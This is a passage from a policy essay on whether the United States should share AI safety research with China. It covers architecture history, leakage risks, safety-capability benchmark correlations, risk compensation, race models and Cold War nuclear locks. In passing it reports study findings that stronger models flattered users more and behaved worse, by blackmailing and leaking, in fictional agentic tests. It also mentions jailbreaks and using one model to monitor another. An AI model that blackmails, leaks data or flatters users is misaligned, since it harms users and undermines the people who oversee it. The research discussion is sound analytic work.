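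Most large language models use a design called the Transformer. To process each new token (a word or part of a word), the model compares it with every earlier token, a procedure called attention. This works well, but doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Another design needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. By 2022 such models did well on audio and other signals but lagged behind Transformers on language. It was unclear whether the design was at fault or Transformers had received more money and engineering effort.

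Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Transformers learn from the text in their prompts and described components called induction heads. When a token reappears, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. They argued that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this explanation to diagnose the weaknesses of designs that need less compute. In one small task, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In another, it had to remember pairs, so that after reading "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then another "a" it would answer "2". A two-layer model with attention solved both perfectly. On the marker task, where guessing would score 5 per cent, two existing low-compute designs scored 36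 and 7 per cent. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens across a text. They built a new layer, H3, to do both, and it scored 100 per cent on the marker task and 99.8 per cent on the pairs.

The improvement carried over to ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The better of the two earlier designs scored 24.0, H3 scored 21.0, and a Transformer of similar size scored 20.6. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer with 19.6, and hybrids of this type could generate text 2.4 times as fast. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, credits H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention.

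A better design, Mamba, replaced H3 within a year. Gu and Dao (2023) designed it so that what the running summary keeps or discards depends on each incoming token. They name the induction-head task as one source of the idea, and they built the architecture partly from H3's. Their model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched Transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as Transformers.

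The trail continues in China, though it is less clear. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Kimi Linear*, a technical report on a mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention, which also keeps a memory of fixed size. For each new token, the model looks up what its memory holds, compares that with the new value and writes in only the difference, while old information fades. Moonshot tested the mechanism on a harder version of the pairs task, which Mamba's successor failed. With the same training, a model with one full-attention layer for every three of the new kind outperformed a model with full attention throughout.

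Moonshot then built its flagship model, Kimi K3, on this mechanism. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 69 of K3's 93 layers use it, and that K3 was the largest model with freely downloadable weights at its release in July 2026. Moonshot reported that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor (Kimi, 2026).

Interpretability research explains at most part of that gain, which came from several changes together, including the way information passes between layers, a sparser use of the model's specialised parts, and better training data. Kimi Delta Attention is also most directly an extension of Gated DeltaNet, a mechanism that treats a model's memory as something to correct continually. A designer could have had that idea without knowing about induction heads, so Moonshot might have built something similar even if Olsson and colleagues had never published.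 The safer conclusion is that interpretability research helped designers see what more efficient models lacked, and that Chinese developers, short of advanced chips because of American export controls, had good reason to pursue such models.

Some researchers now apply interpretability tools to competing model designs. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) checked whether each design had learned an induction mechanism, not only whether it gave the right answers. When the researchers removed a small component from Mamba, it could still solve one of their two recall tasks by using a mechanism like the one in Transformers. A designer who knows which part of a model performs a task can better judge what to keep and what to replace.

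### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues sort areas of safety research by four risks that rivals would face in cooperating on them. Cooperation could advance the best AI systems everywhere, which a state may dislike if it hoped to have those capabilities to itself. It could advance the rival's capabilities in particular. It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's computer networks, which researchers might need to know to estimate the damage from an AI attack. And it could enable sabotage, for example if one side hid a backdoor in jointly written software.

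Each risk has a separate rating for four areas of safety research: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification research develops methods for checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research.

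| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Enables sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

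Verification research is relatively safe to share because verification mostly confirms claims that someone has already made. Given a model and a dataset, a verifier might confirm that the developer trained the model on that data. Working out from scratch what data the developer used would reveal much more. Rivals can also agree beforehand on what a check will show, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did by limiting the resolution of sensors on surveillance aircraft. The remaining risks are practical. An inspector counting chips in a data centre might notice how the operator guards the site, and a state that helped design a checking method might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

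Jointly written protocols reveal even less about how to build stronger models, since the two sides write down what both already know. The main difficulty is political, because governments and companies have often used standard-setting to favour their own industries.

Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster for safety experiments can also train ordinary models. The instructions in an evaluation can reveal how to get a model's best performance. Tests about weapons or cyberattacks also contain expert knowledge of those subjects, a problem that tests for false or biased statements don't have.

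These ratings are informed judgements, and no area is rated worse than moderate. The table has no row for alignment or interpretability, the fields that produced reinforcement learning from human feedback and the induction-head research, so it is little help to an official deciding whether to share an alignment method. The two best-rated areas would also do the least on their own to make a Chinese model safe. Counting chips can help enforce an agreement, and a common definition of an incident can help governments learn from accidents, but neither would help a developer fix a model that deceives its users. Because sharing work in these two areas reveals so little, it is also weak evidence of peaceful aims.

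### How closely safety scores follow capability

If safety and capability overlap, stronger models should score better on safety tests. Ren and colleagues checked this by combining twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then measured the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

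| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | It doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
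| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, students' mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, the top three tests are close to being capability tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, though they warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring. In their data, stronger models scored higher on moral knowledge and also flattered users more.

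Those models are now old. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models from 2024 and 2025, including how they behaved as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Capability, measured by two knowledge tests, correlated at 0.60 with success in handling retail customers' requests, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so the stronger models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. The −0.44 came from 21 models and shrank to −0.16 when the researchers extended the study to 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the correlation was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. The margins of error are wide enough that both changes may be due to chance.

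So the newer work does not support the idea that safety in general comes with capability. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company made them. They do not claim to know the cause, and each company contributed only a few models. But one possible explanation is that some developers have safety methods that work without making a model stronger, and those would be the best ones to share.

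These correlations don't measure leakage, because they compare different models, whereas leakage concerns what happens when a developer adopts a new method or learns something new. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It correlates at about 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, so it is nearly useless for judging which of them is better calibrated, but it may still work well for comparing two calibration methods on a single model. To measure leakage, a developer would likewise have to train the same model with and without the shared method, then compare the safety and capability of the two versions.

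### Testing the 25-to-2 rule

Sheehan gives the example of a method worth sharing with an adversary because it makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. This assumes that someone has compared the two gains. His numbers are illustrative, but they are still worth testing, since an official who had to approve sharing a method would need similar figures.

"25 per cent safer" has no standard meaning. Suppose a model complies with 4 harmful requests in 100, and a new method reduces this to 3. Its failures have fallen by 25 per cent, but its refusal rate has risen by only about 1 per cent, from 96 to 97 in 100. Supporters and opponents of sharing could each cite the figure that suited their case.

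The choice of test matters as well. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a method that made a model less capable could appear to make it safer. On another benchmark, R-Judge, a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a better headline score than five of the 21 models tested.

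"2 per cent more capable" is no clearer, because it could refer to benchmark scores or to effective computing power, which combines the number of chips a developer has with how efficiently its methods use them. On a benchmark, two points can be worth having. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how one developer tried Kimi Delta Attention in place of Gated DeltaNet and adopted it after seeing gains of roughly 2 to 6 points in several subjects. If effective computing power doubles every six months, a 2 per cent gain in it would save the recipient about five days. At the same rate, a gain of 2.5 times, like the one Moonshot reported for K3, would save about eight months. China's best systems are only some months behind, so a leak that saved eight months might close the gap, while one that saved five days would hardly alter it.

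Whether losing five days of lead is too much depends on what a month of lead is worth. In the earlier example, Washington valued a safer rival at 2 units, and valued a month of lead at 1 unit if it sought security and 4 if it sought dominance. By giving up five days, a security-seeking government would lose about 0.17 units and a dominance-seeking one about 0.7. Either would share the method for safety alone, and would refuse only if it valued a month of lead at nearly 12 units. If the 2 per cent instead meant two benchmark points that Chinese developers would otherwise need three months to gain, the losses would be 3 and 12 units, and neither government would share the method for safety alone.

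If AI began to speed up AI research, each month of lead might be worth far more, but a 2 per cent gain would save less time. If effective computing power doubled every two months, that gain would save less than two days. Leakage would then do more harm than before only if the value of a month of lead had more than tripled.

Small capability gains from shared research also add up. Twenty methods that each raised a rival's effective computing power by 2 per cent would together raise it by 49 per cent, saving the rival about three and a half months if effective computing power doubles every six months. The methods might also improve safety a lot, but an agency that approved each method separately could give away several months of lead without deciding to, so it would need to keep a running total of the capability gains.

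The company that invented a method is best placed to measure its effects, because it can train its own models with and without the method. But it might understate the gain in capability to get permission to publish, or overstate it to protect a commercial advantage. A government laboratory could repeat the comparison on smaller models, though the effect might differ in larger ones. Neither the company nor the laboratory could test the method on unreleased Chinese models. Chinese developers would find out how much the method helped them once they had it, but they would have little reason to tell the US government.

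Such a comparison, between models trained with and without a change, would not have flagged the induction-head research, because that research explained how existing models worked and proposed no change to test. Fu and colleagues could draw on the finding in 2022, the year H3 appeared, but Kimi K3 came four years later. Sheehan's rule is useful for a finished method with a narrow purpose, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but officials can't use it to predict what will follow from a new explanation of how models think.

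### Whether Chinese researchers would find it anyway

Keeping to non-technical subjects, as RAND advised in January 2025, would avoid most of these problems. Officials could discuss risk management, incident reporting and which capabilities should count as "red lines", and share lessons from setting up safety institutes. American officials, who were still only discussing incident reporting, might learn from China, where all three AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

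The restriction would lower the risk of leakage, but it would also exclude the subjects on which Chinese developers have the most to learn. RAND itself says the United States clearly leads in technical safety and has less of an advantage in other safety measures. If engagement is meant to make Chinese models safer, comparing rules for incident reports would do less than helping developers prevent incidents.

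RAND argues that even a few months' lead from secrecy could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. It accepts as partly true the objection that secrecy achieves little because China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of the same things.

Strong evidence shows that Chinese researchers can make such discoveries. Kimi Delta Attention is a recent example. Bucknall and colleagues cite an older one, the deep residual network, which a team at Microsoft Research Asia designed in 2015 and which greatly advanced the field.

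But independent discovery reduces the benefit of sharing a method as well as the harm. If Chinese researchers would find a method in six months, sending it now gives them six extra months of better performance and better safety. RAND's argument about timing also applies to both. If a few months of lead could be decisive, so could a few months in which Chinese developers lack a way to prevent a serious accident.

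The reply is a reason to share only if Chinese researchers would find the performance gain sooner than the safety gain. That seems likely for many methods. Developers everywhere have commercial reasons to improve performance, and Moonshot's work on efficient designs is good enough for other companies to adopt. Sheehan notes that research on the safety of the most advanced models is newer in China than in the United States. A method that combined a small, obvious improvement in performance with a less obvious safeguard would therefore be a good candidate for sharing, because Chinese developers would soon find the improvement themselves but might take much longer to find the safeguard.

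RAND's advice makes more sense for automated tests of dangerous skills and the best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, since both could immediately speed up a rival's work. Following it for all technical research would also mean withholding narrow safeguards whose side effects a developer could measure.

### What is already public and what remains private

Much of the research that Washington might offer is already public. The work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, induction heads, H3 and Mamba appeared in open papers. Wang and colleagues, working without institutional backing, ran four agent-safety benchmarks with the official code. Britain's AI Safety Institute and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation each released software for testing models, and an international network of safety institutes used both in a trial exercise.

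Several leading developers have also published safety frameworks that set out how they will identify and manage dangerous capabilities, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. In China, a think tank under the industry ministry organised voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round. American and Chinese scientists already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. Since 2017, China has been the largest foreign partner on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

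Outsiders don't know how much companies and governments keep secret, but some of the categories are clear. Developers don't disclose exactly how they protect their models' weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need to copy. Tests that draw on specialist knowledge of biological weapons or cyberattacks are sensitive, as are the most effective techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which also have commercial value.

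Companies and governments tend to publish the research they consider harmless, so the unpublished research Washington could offer is likely to reveal more about building stronger models, or to be more dangerous, than what Beijing can already read. That makes it harder to choose what to share. Evidence that published safety research has done little harm is also a poor guide to what would happen if Washington shared the rest.

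Standards for protecting model weights might be an exception, because they would do little to help anyone train a stronger model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common technical standards while each kept its own security measures secret, as countries already do with encryption. The standards would not protect Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, but they could keep terrorists or criminals from stealing a more dangerous Chinese model that its developer had chosen not to release. They would also make that model harder for American intelligence agencies to steal, which Washington might regard as a larger loss than a few days of its lead.

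## Whether safer AI leads a rival to deploy sooner

A safety method that reveals nothing about building stronger models can still harm the country that shares it. If the method makes Chinese systems less likely to fail, Chinese companies and commanders may use them sooner, more often or for more dangerous work, and the extra use may cause more accidents than the method prevents. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a safeguard makes each risky act safer.

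### Seat belts and racing cars

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of American car safety. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists devices that the federal government made compulsory in the mid to late 1960s: seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that 20 per cent more people would die on the roads each year without such devices. Peltzman found that the devices had not reduced road deaths. They saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers who felt safer took less care.

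Most later studies of ordinary drivers found a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers responded to the devices with some careless driving, but the engineering gains far outweighed it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved lives, though fewer than the American road safety agency estimated, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks.

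*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that work to 2019. It found that laws letting police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 per cent. If belts had made drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but only a few of the many analyses show such a rise. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his own study "a primitive piece of work". He added that his critics accept that people respond to safeguards and argue only about how much.

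People sometimes respond to added safety by taking much more risk. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the added safety to make faster trips. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major safety rule in American stock car racing led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews.

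Racing drivers may compensate for safer cars more than commuters do, because they gain more from speed. Driving faster saves a commuter a few minutes but may win a racing driver the race. Two states competing over AI are more like the racing drivers, and the countries around them are like the spectators. But unlike a driver, who decides alone and within seconds, a government decides through ministries, regulators and companies that may disagree about the danger.

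### How much extra use would cancel the benefit

RAND applies the argument to AI, warning that "seatbelts and brakes" from America could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons. RAND expects that if AI became more dependable, developers would use it where failures would do more harm, including in military work. Such a system might be safer than its predecessor and still unreliable enough to start a crisis. Even the non-technical exchanges that RAND prefers could have this effect, since an agency with a good procedure for managing risk may be more willing to deploy AI.

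Suppose Chinese agencies deploy 10 powerful systems a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident. They should expect 0.20 accidents a year. An American method then cuts the risk per deployment to 1 per cent. Expected accidents would fall to 0.15 a year if the agencies responded by deploying 15 systems, stay at 0.20 if they deployed 20, and rise to 0.25 if they deployed 25.

Total risk falls only if use grows by a smaller factor than risk per use shrinks. Small improvements are therefore the easiest to cancel. If a method halves the risk per use, use would have to double to cancel the benefit, but if it cuts the risk by a tenth, an increase in use of about 11 per cent is enough.

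Expected harm can rise even when expected accidents fall, if the accidents become more severe. Suppose the first 10 systems are civilian and an accident with one does 1 unit of harm, while the 5 additional systems are military and an accident with one does 10 units. Expected accidents then fall from 0.20 to 0.15, but expected harm rises from 0.20 to 0.60 units.

The rival's response also depends on how safe it believes its systems are. If the method cut the risk only to 1.8 per cent, but officials thought it had cut it to 1 per cent and deployed 15 systems, the expected number of accidents would be 0.27. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* similarly distinguishes behaviour that offsets a safeguard from a supposed psychological urge to keep perceived risk at a preferred level. It concluded that compensation for masks was "at best partial".

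Sharing a test is different from sharing a fix, because a test does not by itself make a model safer. A pathogen test may show Chinese developers that their model is more dangerous than they thought, in which case they would probably delay its release. But the same test could speed up the release if the model passed, and a test that missed dangers would give false confidence.

Sharing safety research could hurt the United States even if it reduced accidents. A drone that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians is less likely to cause a massacre by mistake, but it is also more useful in a war against the United States. This harm is separate from the months of lead that the United States might lose through leaks, because China could gain a better weapon without learning anything about how to build a stronger model.

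That loss could make the gift more convincing. In the earlier example, Washington would share research that shortened its lead by one month whether it sought security or dominance, for a net gain of 4 units if it sought security and 1 if it sought dominance. Suppose a more reliable Chinese military would reduce the gain by 1 unit for a security-seeker and by 2 for a dominance-seeker, which would mind more because it planned to overpower China. The security-seeker would still gain 3 units by sharing, but the dominance-seeker would lose 1 and refuse. Beijing could then treat the gift as some evidence that Washington sought security, but members of Congress would also have a better reason to oppose it.

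### When a state that is behind takes the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology, and in every round it decides whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version makes the state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, which would hurt both states equally. A state that waits may learn more, and at the top level of knowledge it can deploy safely.

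Stafford and colleagues set the harm to each state from a disaster at 1 and the harm from losing the race between 0 and 1. They call the second amount enmity. Both states would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but a state that greatly fears its rival's victory will accept some chance of disaster to avoid losing.

A simple example shows how the laggard, the state that is behind, makes this choice. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 per cent chance of losing without causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.15, the expected harm to the laggard is 0.15 from waiting and 0.175 from deploying, so it waits. Now suppose a shared safety method halves the chance of disaster to 5 per cent and raises the chance of winning to 45 per cent. The expected harm from deploying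 falls to 0.125, so the laggard deploys, and the chance that it causes a disaster rises from zero to 5 per cent.

If enmity is 0.6, the laggard deploys with or without the method, so sharing it cuts the laggard's chance of causing a disaster from 10 per cent to 5. Whether sharing helps depends on whether the laggard would otherwise have held off deploying because of the danger.

In the full model, each state must also guess what the other will do, and the laggard may catch up. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader starts at the middle level of knowledge and the laggard starts at the bottom. The weaker, better-understood version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. The table shows what happens as the most powerful version becomes safer. The last column is derived by applying the model's rules to these settings.

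| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | Leader | Laggard | Both states, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Use the weaker version | About 4% |
| 18% | Uses the weaker version | Waits | Use the most powerful version | About 9% |
| 16% | Uses the most powerful version | Uses the most powerful version | Use the most powerful version | About 17% |
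| 5% | Uses the most powerful version | Uses the most powerful version | Use the most powerful version | About 5% |

Improving the technology from 22 to 16 per cent roughly quadruples the chance of disaster. Only a much larger improvement brings that chance back to about its original level. The leader's behaviour changes even at 18 per cent. The weaker version is no safer than before, but the leader now expects a more reckless contest if the laggard catches up, so it has more reason to finish early.

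With enmity at 0.6, both states use their most powerful versions whether the risk is 22 per cent or 16. The same improvement then lowers the chance of disaster from about 24 per cent to about 17. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce total risk between bitter rivals, who are already taking the risks, than between milder ones.

This is a problem for sharing research that is meant to make a rival both safer and less afraid. If Beijing came to believe that Washington would not exploit a victory, losing would be less bad for Beijing, and enmity would fall. Suppose enmity starts at 0.6 and the technology's risk at 22 per cent. Reassurance that halved enmity on both sides but left the technology unchanged would reduce the chance of disaster from 24 per cent to 4. But if the shared research also cut the technology's risk to 16 per cent, the chance of disaster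 would be 17 per cent, the same as if the research had cut the risk without reassuring anyone. States that were calm enough to wait at the higher risk would deploy at the lower one because waiting no longer seemed necessary.

Sharing safety research that also helps the laggard catch up could reduce the danger in some cases. When enmity is high and the laggard's existing technology gives it a fair chance of winning, it gambles, whereas catching up would let it compete with technology it understands better. But a laggard with little chance of winning gives up, and helping it could draw it into the race. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a general case for narrowing or widening gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

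They advise researchers to consider holding back small safety improvements to powerful weapons until they can make those weapons much safer. Another option is to make a less powerful system safer, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. For AI, that might mean sharing a way to improve the reliability of a system that only advises commanders, while withholding a modest improvement to one that fires without human approval.

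The percentages should not guide an actual decision. The model assumes that both states know the odds, but nobody knows the chance that a new AI system will cause a disaster. It also treats each state as a single actor with one technology, but China has many developers deploying many systems, some of them harmless.

### What sharing reveals about who is ahead

Shared research can also show the recipient how advanced the sender is. A method for supervising models that do original scientific work, for instance, suggests that the sender has such models or expects them soon.

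*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models how such knowledge affects a race. Each state has a given research capability and chooses how much performance to give up for safety. The state with better performance is more likely, but not certain, to win. A race is "decisive" if a small advantage in performance greatly improves the odds of winning.

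If the states learn that they are far apart in capability, they compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the laggard gains little by cutting corners. If they learn that they are close, each has a strong reason to give up safety for a little more performance. In a race that the better performer always wins, the leader's chance of deploying without disaster equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and a gap of 0.09 gives 10 per cent.

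Averaged over all possible gaps, openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that early research is usually less decisive, because nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and that races become more decisive as the remaining steps become clear. If so, openness might ease competition while a technology is new but intensify it near the end of its development.

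Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and American officials believed they were far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about Soviet forces might have prevented the build-up. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, it showed that it really was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up, launching its own satellite four months later. These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety, since a country can build missiles quickly without making each one more likely to go off by accident.

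China's best systems are some months behind the American ones, so the model gives some reason to worry about revealing the gap if both governments think a small lead could be decisive. But anyone can already compare released systems, so Beijing would learn most from shared research on unreleased ones. An old, general test would reveal less than a method designed for a new capability.

### An AI race played for two pounds

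Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with another to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved them forward by 1.5 and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

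Participants who fell behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned predictions had failed. It barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance in one full analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). The pattern also held only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, in which case each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

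The opponent's previous choice had a clearer effect. In the fuller of the two analyses, an opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe next by about 80 per cent. The payoffs help explain why. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player facing someone who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 points by always choosing Unsafe too, but only 5.4 by always choosing Safe. Two players who both always chose Safe could expect 59 points each.

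The experiment is also a rough test of risk compensation. Participants chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 64.0 per cent when it was 10. When the maximum was 10 per cent rather than 60, the risk from a given share of Unsafe choices was a sixth as large, while Unsafe choices were only about 15 per cent more frequent. By the general condition above, the game with the 10 per cent maximum was much safer overall, even though participants took more risks in it.

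Even that modest rise may have another cause. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in analyses that controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics.

A laboratory game can show whether people respond to a rival's behaviour when the rules are the same for everyone, which is hard to observe between governments. It can also show that a plausible prediction is wrong, as it did with the predicted difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. But it can't show how often a state would take such risks. A player who suffered a setback lost a few pounds and did no harm to the opponent, whereas an AI disaster could kill people in both countries. Governments also have months to deliberate, and officials who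 can object. Because every participant had a competitor, the experiment also can't separate the effect of competition on unsafe behaviour from the effect of the higher pay for choosing Unsafe.

### If the rival would deploy anyway

Supporters of sharing can answer RAND that a state under enough pressure will deploy unsafe systems whatever Washington does. If Chinese developers are going to release a model this year in any case, sharing a better safeguard can only make that release less dangerous.

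*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to this view with a model of competing AI companies. In the main scenario, three companies race at full speed and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule made each company devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety research, instead of 5 per cent, the chance would fall to 53.6 per cent while they kept racing. If they instead agreed on a common limit to the speed of research, the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. The figures are illustrative and the model is of companies, not states, but the results suggest that safety work can reduce the danger during a race, though by much less than slowing down would.

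The reply is convincing when something other than danger limits use. If a Chinese company already offers a chatbot to the public, making it safer can't lead to an earlier release. A shortage of advanced chips may also prevent the company from running many more copies. RAND's argument is stronger for systems that officials have built but don't yet trust, such as software that could order a weapon to fire. A modest improvement in safety might persuade them to use it. Both arguments can therefore be right about the same country, and Washington would have to judge each method by the systems it would make safer.

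Officials deciding which argument applies to a particular safety method would need to know which AI systems China is holding back now, and why. Evidence that Chinese regulators or commanders had delayed a system because it failed safety tests would support RAND's argument. The case for sharing would be stronger if similar systems were already in use despite known failures, or if cost and chip shortages had caused the delays.

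Whether sharing safety research reduces failures depends partly on how use changes after safety improves. Anderson and colleagues could measure the effect of seat belt laws because American states adopted them in different years. Chinese developers may also adopt a published safety method at different times. Researchers could then compare how many systems each developer deployed before and after adopting it, how much those systems could do without human approval, and how often they failed. If the method halved failures per use, total failures would still fall if use rose by half, but would rise if use more than doubled. Researchers would need to count harm to outsiders separately, as they would pedestrian deaths in a study of seat belts.

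Serious accidents are rare, so a year without one would be weak evidence that the method had worked. If each deployment carried a 2 per cent risk of a serious accident, 15 deployments would pass without one 74 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent if the risk were 1 per cent. Researchers would have to count smaller failures and near misses instead. Civilian developers might report those, but the Chinese military would be much less likely to, even though RAND's concern about faster deployment applies most strongly to its systems.

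## Cold War offers to share nuclear safeguards and missile defence

The United States has previously had to decide whether to help rivals keep their nuclear weapons under control. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compared four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Three concerned the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that later inspired the call for an AI equivalent. Washington shared the idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but withheld the locks from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after 2001. In the fourth case, American and Russian weapons engineers exchanged information about warhead safety from 1994 to 2007. An unauthorised launch by any of these countries could have been catastrophic, so Washington had a selfish reason to help all of them. Ding wanted to explain why it helped only some.

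### Telling Moscow about locks

The first PALs were essentially combination locks on the circuit that armed a weapon. In 1962 the Kennedy administration ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Between 1961 and 1963, Americans also let the Soviet Union know about the idea. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Americans also raised the subject at Pugwash, a network of scientists and public figures from both sides of the Cold War, and at a meeting in Chicago.

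Soviet engineers already knew how to build warheads and did not need Americans to supply or install a lock. It helped them just to learn that such a lock was practical and that the United States thought it worth the trouble. The United States shared this without giving away codes or wiring diagrams, and without requiring the Soviets to put foreign parts in their weapons. How much these hints influenced later Soviet locks is uncertain, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to control their weapons tightly.

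The Americans shared a concept, not a finished device. A modern equivalent would be to tell Beijing that American developers had found it useful to have one model monitor another, and let Chinese engineers work out how to build such a system.

Any reassurance Moscow took from McNaughton's speech would have come from what it revealed about American weapons rather than from the help it gave with Soviet ones. Soviet leaders feared that West German forces might gain control of the American nuclear weapons in West Germany, and a lock whose code stayed with the Americans made that less likely.

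### Why later locks were harder to share

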